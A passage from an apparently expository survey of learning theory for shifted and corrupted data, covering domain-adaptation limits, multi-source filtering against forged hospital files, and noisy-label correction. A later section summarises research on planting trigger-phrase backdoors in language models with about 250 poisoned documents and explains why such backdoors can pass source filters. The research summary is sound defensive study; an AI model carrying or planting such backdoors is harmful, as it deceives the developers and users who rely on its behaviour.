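Suppose no patient returned at the old hospital, and at the new one either nobody returns or everybody does. Both possibilities satisfy the two assumptions and give the learner the same data. Whatever the learner predicts, its error rates under the two possibilities add up to 100%, so under one of them it is wrong about at least half the patients. Therefore, however much data any learner has, one of the two possibilities gives it an error rate of at least 50% with probability at least one half.

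A doctor would reject the second possibility, because a patient with a reading of 122 should not differ much from patients with 121 and 123. Covariate shift doesn't express that belief, since it only concerns patients with identical readings, but a small λ does. If everybody returned at the new hospital, no cut-off would be right at both hospitals, and λ would be close to 1.

The other negative result needs a different construction, in which the old hospital's patients are spread evenly over a risk score from 0 to 100 and the new hospital admits only patients who score above 99. Each cut-off in H predicts a return for everyone below it and no return for everyone above it. At the old hospital, everyone returned except patients who scored between 97 and 99. A cut-off at 100 therefore misclassifies 2% of the old hospital's patients, while a cut-off at 97 misclassifies only the 1% who score above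 99.

Ordinary training picks the cut-off at 97, which predicts that nobody at the new hospital will return. Importance weighting uses only the old hospital's patients above 99, who all returned, and predicts that everybody will. If the new patients all return too, weighting is right about all of them and ordinary training about none. If none return, the results are reversed. The learner has the same data in both cases, and λ is small in both because each has a cut-off that does well at both hospitals.

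The opposite behaviour violates covariate shift in the example as it stands, but Ben-David, Luu and colleagues fix this with the odd and even trick. They give the two hospitals alternating scores above 99, so the hospitals share no score in that range. Covariate shift then holds whether or not the new patients return. The researchers also show how to adapt these examples so that the source covers every case in the target, by giving the missing readings a share of the source patients too small to affect the result.

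Stronger assumptions can make the problem solvable, but the learner may still need a lot of data. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner find that even when a small class contains a perfect predictor for the target, and the source and target are closely related, the total number of records needed can grow without limit as the number of possible records grows. They also describe settings in which most of those records can be unlabelled and come from the target. Unlabelled target data provably helps in these settings, because the learner needs no more labelled source data than in ordinary learning.

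The impossibility theorems cover every possible algorithm, so they still hold for the methods of 2025 and 2026. Where they apply, a new method can succeed only if it has target labels or makes a further assumption about how the target's labels relate to the source's. Nobody can check such an assumption without target labels. Later bounds replaced the divergence with other distances, but most kept an unknown term like λ. About two thirds of the results that Redko and colleagues tabulated in 2020 contain a term that the learner cannot estimate.

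The assumption therefore has to come from someone who knows the subject. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues say it should be mathematically precise, strong enough to prove a guarantee, and something an expert could judge for the task at hand. They thought very few of the assumptions then in use met all three requirements.

### Choosing and weighting several sources

With several sources, the learner can decide how much to rely on each. Crammer, Kearns and Wortman (2008), in *Learning from Multiple Sources*, study the simplest version of this choice, which is to use a source fully or leave it out. In their model every source has the same mix of patients, but the sources may label those patients differently. The learner knows a disparity for each source, which is an upper limit on how often its labels would differ from the target's. It ranks the sources by disparity and trains on the nearest ones.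 If those contain n records in total, the excess risk is at most

2 · (average disparity per record) + √(32 · (d ln(2en/d) + ln(8N/δ)) / n)

where e ≈ 2.718. Adding a more distant source raises the first term and lowers the second.

Suppose one of the ten hospitals wants a predictor for its own patients. Its own disparity is zero, four other hospitals have 2%, and the remaining five have 30%. With 10,000 records per hospital, d = 21 and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.74 if the hospital uses only its own file, 0.40 if it adds the four similar ones, and 0.58 if it uses all ten. These values are far too high to be realistic forecasts, and Crammer and colleagues concede that the bound can be loose. They use it to choose the sources, and here it is lowest for the sensible choice of the hospital's own file and the four similar ones.

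Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues extend their bound to any weighting of the sources. Sampling error is lowest when every record counts equally, so favouring some sources increases it, but a suitable mixture can resemble the target better than any single source does. If half of the new hospital's patients are children, neither a children's hospital nor an adult hospital resembles it, but an equally weighted mixture of the two may match it closely. Domain adaptation can then succeed even though every source differs from the target.

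### Preparing for any mixture

The right weights depend on the target's mix of patients, which the learner may not know. In *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources*, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh ask whether one predictor can work for every mix. In their setting, each source supplies the distribution of its patients and a predictor whose average loss on those patients is at most ε. The target is an unknown mixture of the sources.

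Averaging the predictors can fail badly. Suppose every patient at the children's hospital returns and nobody at the adult hospital does. The children's predictor always outputs 1, meaning "will return", and the adult predictor always outputs 0, so each is always right for its own hospital's patients. An average that puts weight z on the children's predictor always outputs z, which is off by 1 − z for each child and by z for each adult. On an equal mix of patients, the mean error is therefore 1/2 for every z.

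The remedy is to let the weights depend on the patient. For each patient, the learner weights a source's predictor by a fixed weight for the source times how likely that source is to produce such a patient. In the example, the learner then uses the children's predictor for children and the adult predictor for adults, and the error is zero. If the learner knows the target's mixture and uses its proportions as the fixed weights, the loss is at most ε.

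If the learner does not know the mixture, equal weights can give a loss of up to Nε. But Mansour and colleagues prove that some choice of weights gives a single combined predictor whose loss is at most ε, plus an arbitrarily small amount, on every mixture. They use a fixed-point theorem to show that some weights make the loss almost the same on every source. When the mixture's proportions equal those weights, the loss is at most about ε, by the result for known mixtures. The loss on each source is therefore also at most about ε, and so is the loss on any mixture.

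This argument treats the correct labelling as fixed, and the weights may depend on it. If one set of weights has to work for every labelling consistent with the sources' predictors, the guarantee weakens to 3ε. *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (2012) extends the theory to targets that are not mixtures of the sources. The guarantee then depends on the Rényi divergence between the target and the mixtures. This divergence is infinite if the target includes patients that no source could produce.

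Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, apply the same idea to training. Federated learning is distributed learning on many separate devices, such as phones. The usual method minimises the average loss over all the training data, but the people who use the model may be a different mix from those who supplied the data. Their example is a model trained mostly on expensive phones, whose owners are largely technical users, and then used by everyone. They instead choose the predictor h that minimises

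max over w of (w₁L₁(h) + … + w_N L_N(h))

where Lᵢ(h) is the loss on source i and the weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. If every such w is possible, the maximum is simply the loss on the worst source.

Their proof that this can beat the usual method, even with unlimited data, uses two sources. In hospital terms, all patients with a certain condition return at one hospital, and half do at the other. With equal numbers of records, the model trained on the average predicts a 75% chance of return. Its cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, is 0.29 at the first hospital and 0.84 at the second. A model that predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69 at both. The higher loss at the first hospital is worth accepting if the model may end up serving patients like those at the second.

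The target could consist entirely of patients from one source, so every source needs enough data of its own. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) points out that the guarantee depends on the smallest sample, so it is loose for phones that each hold only a few hundred examples.

Distributionally robust optimisation means choosing the predictor with the smallest worst-case loss over a set of possible distributions. In one common version, the set contains every distribution close to a single training dataset, so the predictor has to withstand small changes between training and use. Mohri and colleagues instead use the mixtures of the sources, and the sources may differ from each other by any amount.

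"Worst case" here refers to the patients on whom the chain will use the model. Mohri and colleagues assume that every training file is an honest random sample from its source, but the adversary in the previous section violates that assumption. Suppose nine hospitals report that every patient with the condition returned, and the tenth falsely reports that none did. A model trained on the pooled files predicts a 90% chance of return. A model that minimises the loss on the worst source predicts 50%, because it must fit the false records as closely as the true ones. A method that protects against an unexpected mix of patients can therefore give a forger more influence than pooling does.

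### Correcting labels with known error rates

Domain adaptation usually assumes that the source's labels are correct. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues) studies data in which only the labels can be wrong. Each true "returned" becomes "did not return" with probability ρ₊, and each true "did not return" becomes "returned" with probability ρ₋. The flips are independent of each other and depend only on the true label. The learner knows both rates, and they add up to less than 1. If they added up to 1, the recorded label would contain no information. With ρ₊ = 0.6 and ρ₋ = 0.4, for example, 40% of the patients who came back and 40% of those who didn't would be recorded as "returned".

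The idea is to change the loss so that the errors cancel out on average. Let ℓ₊ be the loss of a prediction if the patient truly returned, and ℓ₋ its loss if the patient did not. The learner needs two replacement losses, a for records marked "returned" and b for records marked "did not return", that average out to the true loss in both cases:

(1 − ρ₊)·a + ρ₊·b = ℓ₊

ρ₋·a + (1 − ρ₋)·b = ℓ₋

Solving these two equations gives

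a = ((1 − ρ₋)·ℓ₊ − ρ₊·ℓ₋) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

b = ((1 − ρ₊)·ℓ₋ − ρ₋·ℓ₊) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

Suppose a hospital misses 30% of returns because those patients went to a different hospital, but never records a return that didn't happen. Then ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0. The loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct prediction. For the prediction "will return", ℓ₊ = 0 and ℓ₋ = 1, so a = −0.3/0.7, or about −0.43, and b = 1. For "will not return", ℓ₊ = 1 and ℓ₋ = 0, so a = 1/0.7, or about 1.43, and b = 0.

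If 60 of 100 similar patients really return, the file will typically show 42 returns and 58 non-returns. An ordinary learner counts 58 mistakes for "will return" and 42 for "will not return", so it wrongly predicts "will not return". The corrected loss is 42 × (−0.43) + 58 × 1 = 40 for "will return" and 42 × 1.43 = 60 for "will not return". These totals match the number of mistakes each prediction really makes, even though nearly a third of the returns are missing from the file.

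Natarajan and colleagues prove that, as the sample grows, the predictor with the lowest corrected loss approaches the best predictor in the class as judged on the true labels. The correction amplifies chance variation, more so as the sum of the two rates approaches 1, so the learner needs more data. For estimating the return rate in the group above, 10,000 of these faulty records are about as useful as 4,800 correct ones, while a filter that rejected the file would leave the chain with none of these records.

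They also prove a guarantee for a simpler correction, which leaves the labels alone and changes the weight given to each kind of mistake. In the example, a mistake on a record marked "returned" should have a weight of 0.65 and a mistake on any other record 0.35. The weighted mistakes then total 58 × 0.35 = 20.3 for "will return" and 42 × 0.65 = 27.3 for "will not return", so the learner again chooses correctly. Many standard programs already allow such weights. On artificial data with 40% of the labels corrupted, the two methods reached over 88% accuracy.

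Natarajan and colleagues mention deliberate corruption as one source of noisy labels, but their proofs hold only if labels are flipped at random within each class. A forger who falsifies the labels of one group of patients could match the overall flip rates and still break that condition.

### When no source is clean

Modelling the damage helps most where the worst-case approach has no guarantee, as when all ten hospitals run the software that misses patients who return elsewhere. Comparing the files would not reveal the fault, because all ten have it. But if the chain knows that 30% of returning patients go elsewhere, and those patients are otherwise like the rest, it can use the corrected loss to learn the right predictor from the same ten files.

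A correct model of the corruption can also help when most sources are corrupted. Suppose seven of the ten hospitals enter weights in pounds, and the target uses kilograms. A learner that follows the majority would treat the seven hospitals' figures as correct. If the model identifies which hospitals use pounds, the learner can instead multiply their figures by 0.4536 and use all 100,000 records. Knowing how the children's hospital differs from the others also makes its records useful, even to a chain that treats mostly adults, because they can inform predictions about the chain's future child patients.

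In each case, the decisive fact comes from outside the ten files. To learn how many returns the software misses, the chain could check insurance claims or call a few hundred patients recorded as not having returned.

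## Whether learning is possible at all against such an adversary

A chain that cannot make such checks must rely on the records alone. If the records have been merged into one dataset, an adversary who controls a fixed fraction of them can keep the error above a certain level, however many records the chain collects. If the files are still separate and fewer than half of them are corrupted, the chain can get as close as it likes to the best predictor in its class by collecting more records in each file. Computer scientists published a proof of the first result in 1993 and of the second in 2020.

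### The floor for a single dataset

Under malicious noise at rate α, chance decides which examples the adversary may replace. Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that no learner can then guarantee an error below α/(1 − α). Under nasty noise, the adversary chooses which examples to replace, and Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) showed in *PAC learning with nasty noise* that the bound rises to 2α. For α = 10%, these bounds are the 11% and 20% mentioned earlier. More data or computing power cannot lower them, and they apply to almost every class of predictors, since the proofs require little more than two predictors that disagree about some case.

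The argument uses two possible worlds in which the learner receives the same data. Suppose 20% of the chain's patients have a certain syndrome. In one world all of them return within the month, and in the other none do. Nothing else differs, and H contains a correct predictor for each world.

Of 10,000 records, about 2,000 describe patients with the syndrome. The nasty adversary tosses a coin for each of these records and reverses the label if it lands heads, which changes about 1,000 records, or 10% of the file. In either world, the learner then sees about 1,000 syndrome patients who returned and 1,000 who did not, in random order. Any fixed prediction about the syndrome is wrong for 20% of all patients in one of the two worlds. Since the learner cannot tell the worlds apart, in at least one of them it makes the wrong choice with probability at least one half. A million records would not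 help, because the learner would see about 100,000 syndrome patients who returned and 100,000 who did not.

When chance picks the examples, the adversary has to settle for a smaller group. Suppose a ninth of the patients have the syndrome, and the adversary may replace a random 1,000 of the 10,000 records. The 9,000 records it cannot touch include about 1,000 syndrome patients with true labels. It fills its own 1,000 places with syndrome patients who have the opposite label, and the count is even again. In general, if p is the syndrome's share of patients, true and false records balance when

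(1 − α) · p = α

so p = α/(1 − α). An adversary that controls more records than it needs can leave some of them as they are.

The adversary succeeds by concentrating its false records on one group. The random label errors discussed earlier are easier to handle because they affect every group alike. If 40% of labels flip at random, about 60% of the labels in every group are still correct, and a large enough sample reveals the majority. An adversary that falsifies 10% of the records can put them all in one group and produce a tie there between correct and incorrect labels.

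Empirical risk minimisation matches the lower bound if some predictor in H is always right, because its error is then at most 2α, apart from sampling error. On the corrupted sample, the perfect predictor can be wrong only on the records that the adversary inserted, which are at most a fraction α of the sample. The predictor with the fewest mistakes therefore makes at most that many, so it is wrong on at most that many untouched records. Even if it is also wrong on every record that the adversary removed, it errs on at most 2α of the original sample.

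Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, calls the lower bound unsatisfactory, because the data look like the output of a random process while the learner has to give a fixed answer. A predictor may instead toss a coin for each syndrome patient, or equivalently report a 50% chance of return. In the example it would then be wrong for 10% of all patients in both worlds, rather than for 20% in one of them. Blanc works out the lowest error that such randomised predictors can guarantee, shown here with the values for α = 10%:

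| Adversary | Fixed answers | Randomised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | α/(1 − α), or 11.1% | half of that, or 5.6% |
| Nasty | 2α, or 20% | 3α/2, or 15% |
| Nasty, but the learner knows the mix of patients | 2α, or 20% | α, or 10% |

To learn the mix of patients, the chain only needs a trustworthy sample of records without outcomes. Blanc also proves that fixed answers can do about as well as randomised ones when no single kind of record is common in the data. With 20 measurements per patient, exact repeats are rare, so the floors for fixed answers may be too high for the hospitals. But the floors for randomised answers are above zero, and they do not fall as the dataset grows.

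These results concern the average error over all patients. An adversary who wants to cause an error for one particular patient, and knows who that is, can do more harm. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, prove that if no predictor in the class is perfect, the lowest excess error against such an adversary is on the order of √(dα), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension and α is the fraction of records corrupted. With d = 21 and 0.1% of the records corrupted, √(dα) is about 0.14.

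The square root comes from an argument about a coin that may slightly favour heads or tails. A good learner must predict tails if the chance of heads is well below one half, and heads if it is well above. Somewhere in between, a small change in the data must alter its prediction noticeably. An adversary who knows the outcome of the toss to be predicted can use that change to push the prediction towards the wrong answer. With d groups of patients, the adversary can use its entire budget on its target's group, which multiplies the corrupted share of that group's records by d.

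### What changes when the files are separate

Suppose the records arrive in ten files and the adversary controls three of them. Whether patients with the syndrome always return or never return, seven files reflect the truth, and the adversary can make the other three show the opposite. Because it cannot change the seven, the two worlds produce different collections of files once the files are long enough to contain patients with the syndrome. The adversary could make the collections look the same only if it controlled at least half of the files.

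Konstantinov and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem that covers every kind of corruption. To state it, let s(n, δ) be the gap that uniform convergence allows between empirical and true risk for n records, which for a class of VC dimension d is the c · √((d + ln(1/δ))/n) quoted earlier. If k, the number of clean sources, is more than N/2, there is a learner for which, with probability at least 1 − δ,

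excess risk ≤ 2 · s(km, δ/2) + 6α · s(m, δ/(2N))

against every fixed-set adversary.

The term 2 · s(km, δ/2) is what ordinary training would guarantee if the learner knew which k sources were clean and used only those. The term with 6α is added because the learner doesn't know this. A corrupted file can go unnoticed if it deviates from the clean ones by no more than chance might make a single file of m records deviate, and the added term is proportional to the fraction of files that can do this.

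If three of ten hospitals are corrupted and each hospital sends 10,000 records, the two terms are about 0.04 and 0.09, with d = 21, 95% confidence and c taken as 1. With a hundred times as many records from every hospital, both terms fall to a tenth of those values. With N fixed, they approach zero as m grows, so the learner's error approaches that of the best predictor in H. Every class with uniform convergence is therefore multi-source PAC-learnable. For predictors with two possible labels, these are all the classes learnable from clean data. If the same 30% of corrupted records were scattered at random through a single dataset, the floor for fixed answers would be 0.3/0.7, or 43%.

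Against a flexible-set adversary, the δ/2 in the first term is divided by the number of ways to choose k sources out of N. The adversary picks the surviving sources after seeing the data, so the proof works only if every possible set of k files is typical. In the example, there are 120 ways to choose seven hospitals from ten, but this increases the first term by just 9% because the term depends on δ only through a logarithm.

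### The filter and its proof

The learner that achieves this bound works as follows.

1. Compute the discrepancy between every pair of files.
2. Keep a file if its discrepancy is at most 2 · s(m, δ/(2N)) with at least half of N other files, rounding down if N is odd.
3. Merge the files that remain, and pick the predictor in H with the fewest mistakes on them.

With ten hospitals, the filter keeps a file only if at least five others are close to it. If three colluding hospitals submit the same false file, each copy is close to the other two, so the filter rejects all three unless they are also close to files from at least three honest hospitals.

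The proof first shows that every clean file passes. With high probability, every predictor's empirical risk on each clean file is within s(m, δ/(2N)) of its true risk. Its empirical risks on any two clean files then differ by at most twice that amount, which is the threshold. Clean files are in the majority, so each has enough clean neighbours to pass, whatever the adversary submits.

The other half of the proof shows that a corrupted file that passes does little harm. There are too few corrupted files to make up all the neighbours it needs to pass, so it must be close to at least one clean file. For every predictor in H, the risk on the corrupted file is within 2s of the risk on that clean file, where s stands for s(m, δ/(2N)). The risk on the clean file is within s of the true risk, so the risk on the corrupted file is within 3s of the true risk.

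The bound follows by averaging. All k clean files are kept, so corrupted files make up at most a fraction α of the merged data. A predictor's risk on the merged data therefore differs from its true risk by at most s(km, δ/2) + 3α · s(m, δ/(2N)). Choosing the predictor with the fewest mistakes can double this gap, as in the three-step argument for a clean sample, which gives the coefficients 2 and 6.

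The proof uses probability only for the clean files, so the same inequalities hold even if a forger studies the filter and makes files that fall just below its threshold. The theorem doesn't account for computing time, and practical versions have to approximate the discrepancy.

### An example with five hospitals

Suppose five hospitals, A to E, send 10,000 records each. Patients' risk scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Everyone who scores above 50 returns and nobody else does. H consists of threshold classifiers, each of which predicts a return for all patients who score above some cut-off. This class has a VC dimension of one, and with 95% confidence and c = 1, the filter's threshold is about 0.05. With five files, each needs two close neighbours to pass the filter.

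Now let D and E reverse every label. The cut-off at 50 makes no mistakes on a clean file and is wrong about every record in a reversed one, so the discrepancy between them is 1. Two clean files of this size typically have a discrepancy of about 0.01, because they contain different random patients. The distance matrix then looks like this:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
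| B | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |

A, B and C each have two close neighbours and pass the filter. D and E agree with each other as closely as the honest hospitals do, but each has only one close neighbour, so the filter rejects both. The learner trains on 30,000 clean records.

Suppose instead that D and E falsify only 2% of their labels, by marking patients who score between 50 and 52 as "did not return". This changes any predictor's error on their files by at most 0.02. Their discrepancy from the clean files is typically no more than about 0.03, so both pass. The merged data now contain 400 false labels among 50,000 records, or 0.8%, so the forgery shifts any predictor's pooled error by at most 0.008. At worst, this could make the learner prefer a predictor whose error is 0.016 higher than necessary.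 Here it does no harm, because the correct cut-off at 50 makes 400 mistakes on the merged data, while the forgers' preferred cut-off at 52 makes 600.

If the forgers falsify as many as 10% of the labels, D and E are about 0.10 away from the clean files, and the filter removes them. They shift the pooled error most, by about 0.02, if they stay just below the threshold of 0.05. With a million records per hospital, the threshold falls to 0.005 and the largest shift to about 0.002.

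The filter reacts only to changes in the predictors' errors, so a hospital could invent all 10,000 of its patients and still pass if the invented scores and outcomes follow the true pattern. The invented data would be as useful as real data for training a predictor from H.

Richer classes need a higher threshold. For ten hospitals and weighted scores of 20 measurements, the threshold is about 0.10 with 10,000 records per hospital. In the earlier example, 1% of patients have a rare condition, and the tenth hospital devotes a tenth of its file to false records about them. If H can treat these patients separately, that file's discrepancy from the others is also about 0.10, so the file might just pass. With 100,000 records per hospital, the threshold falls to about 0.03 and the filter rejects the file. To pass, the tenth hospital could include only about 3,000 false records. The other nine hospitals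 send 9,000 true records about these patients, so the learner gets the condition right.

### Why merging first fails

The filter works only if the learner still knows which records arrived together. As noted earlier, Konstantinov and colleagues prove that no learner that merges the files first is safe, and this holds even against the fixed-set adversary. The theorem applies to any class with two predictors that agree on one case and disagree on another, and to any number of records per source. It covers every learner that merges the data and then runs an ordinary single-dataset method. For each such learner there is a target distribution on which some predictor in H is perfect, and an adversary such that the learner's error exceeds

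α / (8(1 − α))

with probability greater than 1/20.

The proof again uses two worlds and a rare group, which now makes up α/(2(1 − α)) of the patients, or 5.6% when one hospital out of ten is corrupted. The nine clean files then contain about 5,000 such patients among their 90,000 records. The adversary counts them, puts the same number into the tenth file with the opposite label, and fills the remaining places with correctly labelled patients of the common kind. In the merged data the group has about 5,000 records with each label, and the data are the same in both worlds.

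The guaranteed error in this example is only about 1.4% because the theorem has to hold even for very short files, where the clean sources may contain more of these patients than the adversary has room to match. With 10,000 records per hospital, the adversary almost always has enough room. A learner that gives fixed answers is then wrong about the whole group, which is 5.6% of all patients, with probability about one half or more in at least one of the two worlds.

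If the files were kept separate, the attack would be obvious. Each of the nine clean files has about 556 patients from the group, all with the same outcome, while the tenth has 5,000 with the opposite outcome. The predictor that is correct for the clean files is wrong on about half of the patients in the tenth, so the discrepancy is about 0.5.

The multi-source problem is solvable because the learner can tell which records came from the same hospital. Restricting the adversary to corrupting whole files, so that it cannot pick individual records, is not enough, because the theorem shows that this adversary still defeats every learner that merges the files first. Sophisticated outlier removal or robust statistics do not help such a learner, since the two worlds produce identical merged data. The learner does not need the hospitals' names or any opinion about their honesty, but it loses its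 protection if the chain's database drops the column that links each record to its hospital.

### Small amounts of poisoned text

Large language models are the most prominent systems trained on pooled data from sources that nobody has fully checked. Their developers collect text from the public web, where an attacker can publish or edit pages. Researchers have used small amounts of poisoned text to plant hidden behaviours in such models, and have measured how much it lowers their overall quality.

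Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed in documents meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger phrase. Here the behaviour was producing gibberish. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text.

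The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered much more than their share. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In their tests, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. Other backdoors have been more durable. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which an adversary controlled 0.1% of the initial training data, and the effects lasted through later training meant to make the model helpful and safe.

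The two-world argument may explain why the share matters so little. To control the prediction for a group of patients, the adversary has to match the number of true records about that group. If the trigger phrase never occurs in clean text, there are no true records to match, however much clean text is added. The adversary then needs only enough poisoned documents for the model to learn the pattern. This is consistent with the low floors for such a tiny α, because those floors concern the average error on ordinary cases, and the backdoored models behaved normally without the trigger.

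General quality, by contrast, does depend on the poisoned share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in that one received a known share of randomly corrupted text, and compared how well the two predicted clean text. The loss of quality grew roughly as a non-integer power of the poisoned share. The exponent changed during training and was higher for larger models, so a measurement on a small model is a poor guide to a large one.

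A simple calculation predicts that error rises with the square of the poisoned share when that share is small. The poison moves the model's parameters by an amount proportional to its share, and near the best setting the error rises with the square of that movement. Halder and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth model of training gives this answer in general, so their measurements call for a different explanation. They propose that rare examples carry much of the useful information. Training that limits the influence of extreme examples loses some of this information, while training without such limits lets in more of the poison. They work this out exactly for a simplified regression problem and offer it as a hypothesis for language models. Because their corruption is random, the measurements are weak evidence of what an attacker could do with the same share of the text.

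Keeping the sources apart would help less here than it does for the hospitals. Developers can record which website each page came from, but many sites supply only a few pages and an attacker can easily open new sites, so developers can't count on long files or an honest majority of sources. Even with both, the multi-source theorem would not rule out a backdoor. A site that puts a trigger phrase into a small fraction of its pages barely changes any predictor's average error, so its file can pass the filter. The theorem bounds the error on the target distribution, where the trigger almost never occurs, but the attacker can supply the trigger once the model is in use.

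## What the guarantee costs in data

An adversary that controls some of the files makes the clean ones less useful, and the multi-source theorem shows by how much. For classes whose uniform-convergence error shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size, Konstantinov and colleagues bound the excess risk against a fixed-set adversary by a quantity of the order of

1/√(km) + α/√m

This leaves out constants, logarithms and the richness of the class. As in the full theorem, the first term is the sampling error for the clean records, and the second is the added error from not knowing which files are clean. Against a flexible-set adversary, the fourth root of α replaces α in the second term.

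With ten hospitals, two of them corrupted, N = 10, α = 0.2 and k = 8:

| Term | m = 100 | m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√(km) | 0.035 | 0.0035 |
| α/√m (fixed-set) | 0.020 | 0.0020 |
| ⁴√α/√m (flexible-set) | 0.067 | 0.0067 |

If the files are 100 times longer, every term is ten times smaller. The numbers are useful for comparing arrangements, but the real bounds are much larger because of the omitted factors.

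### More hospitals or longer files

Suppose each hospital sends only 100 records, a fifth of the hospitals are corrupted, and the chain keeps adding hospitals.

| N | 1/√(km) | α/√m | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.031 |
| 1,000 | 0.0035 | 0.020 | 0.024 |
| 10,000 | 0.0011 | 0.020 | 0.021 |

The sampling error goes to zero, but the adversary's term stays at 0.02. Ten hospitals with 10,000 records each and 1,000 clinics with 100 records each both supply 100,000 records, but the two terms add up to 0.0055 for the hospitals and 0.024 for the clinics. With only 100 records per file, 200 forged files can all deviate in the same direction by a meaningful amount without standing out.

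The adversary's term in the full bound gets slightly worse as hospitals join. With more honest files, there is a greater chance that one of them is atypical, so the filter needs a higher threshold to keep them all. For weighted scores of 20 measurements, with 10,000 records per hospital and 95% confidence, the term rises from 0.062 with ten hospitals to 0.067 with 1,000.

All this assumes that the corrupted share stays the same as sources are added. If only two hospitals are corrupted no matter how many join, α is 2/N, and the adversary's term shrinks faster than the sampling error. The two terms are equal when α = 1/√k. As a rule of thumb, the adversary adds no more error than sampling does if it controls fewer than about √N of the N sources, which is 10 of 100 hospitals (10%) but only 100 of 10,000 phones (1%).

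### Whether an honest hospital gains by sharing

A hospital that trusts nobody can train on its own data alone, with an error of order 1/√m. If it joins nine others, two of which are corrupted, the rate above is about 0.55 times as large (1/√8 + 0.2). Konstantinov and colleagues take this as an argument for cooperation, since an honest party gains by sharing its data even if some of the others are malicious, provided that α is reasonably small.

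How small depends on the constants. In the full theorem the adversary's term has a coefficient of 6, while ordinary training has a coefficient of only 2. With the same settings as before and 10,000 records per hospital, the bounds on excess risk are:

| Training data | Bound |
|---|---|
| The hospital's own file | 0.098 |
| Ten files, none corrupted | 0.031 |
| Ten files, one corrupted | 0.064 |
| Ten files, two corrupted | 0.097 |
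| Ten files, three corrupted | 0.131 |

The theorem therefore guarantees a clear gain when one hospital in ten is corrupted and almost none when two in ten are. Even with a great many hospitals, it guarantees a gain only if fewer than a third are corrupted. These are upper limits, so the last row doesn't mean that sharing would do harm. The theorem also doesn't use the fact that an honest hospital knows its own file is clean.

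### Where the fourth root comes from

Against a flexible-set adversary, the proof requires every set of k files to be typical, and there are up to 2^(H(α)·N) such sets, where H(α) is the binary entropy of α. The bound includes the square root of this number's logarithm divided by km, the number of clean records. N cancels, leaving a term of order √(H(α)/m). Konstantinov and colleagues then replace H(α) with the simpler but larger 2√(α(1 − α)), which produces the fourth root. Keeping the entropy would give roughly √(α·log(1/α)) for small α, which is already better than the fourth root.

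Konstantinov and colleagues believe the fourth root is an artefact of their proof. The coin example from earlier supports this view. If an adversary removes the 1% of sources with the most heads, the average of the rest falls by about 0.027 of one file's standard deviation. That is much closer to α = 0.01 than to the fourth root of α, which is 0.32. However, the example concerns a single average, and the theorem must hold for every predictor in the class at once.

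### A floor for every learner

Konstantinov and colleagues also prove a lower bound. It applies to every learner and to any class with two predictors that agree on one case and disagree on another. For each such learner there is a distribution on which some predictor in the class is perfect, and a fixed-set adversary that pushes the learner's error above

α/(8m)

with probability greater than 1/20.

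The proof uses a rare kind of patient who makes up a fraction α/(2m) of all patients. With ten hospitals, α = 0.2 and m = 10,000, this is one patient in 100,000. The eight clean files contain 0.8 such patients on average, and there is only about a 5% chance that more than two of these files contain one. When at most two do, the adversary copies each of them into one of its own two files and reverses the rare patient's label. It fills any file left over with correctly labelled ordinary patients. The learner then receives the same collection of files whether the true label is "returned" or "did not return", so it can only guess the label.

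Adding hospitals doesn't help, because with 1,000 of them, about 80 clean files contain such a patient, but the adversary can copy such patients into the 200 files it controls. Without an adversary, those 80 files would be enough to answer the question, and the error would fall in proportion to 1/(Nm).

For α = 0.2, the lower bound is 0.00025 at m = 100 and 0.0000025 at m = 10,000. The corresponding term in the upper bound is 0.02 at m = 100 and 0.002 at m = 10,000. Constants aside, they differ by a factor of √m, so either the learner uses more data than necessary or the lower bound is too low.

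If the labels are free of noise, a better learner is one that picks the predictor that makes at least one error in the fewest files. The perfect predictor makes errors only in corrupted files, so the chosen predictor makes errors in at most αN files. A predictor with a small risk r makes at least one error in a clean file with probability about rm. If there are enough sources for these frequencies to be reliable, the chosen predictor's risk is therefore at most about α/m when α is small. This means the lower bound is of the right order for noise-free labels and many sources.

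The same method fails when honest labels contain some noise. If 1% of outcomes are unpredictable, even the best predictor makes about 100 mistakes in every file of 10,000 records, so counting files with no mistakes is useless.

### Two coins

*Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) gives a construction that settles the noisy case. The paper uses it to study how to estimate probabilities, but it also applies to prediction.

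Suppose all patients have identical records and the same chance of returning, either 50.7% or 49.3%. The class contains the predictors "everybody returns" and "nobody returns". The wrong one has an excess risk of 1.4 percentage points. Each file has 100 records, and a fifth of the files are corrupted.

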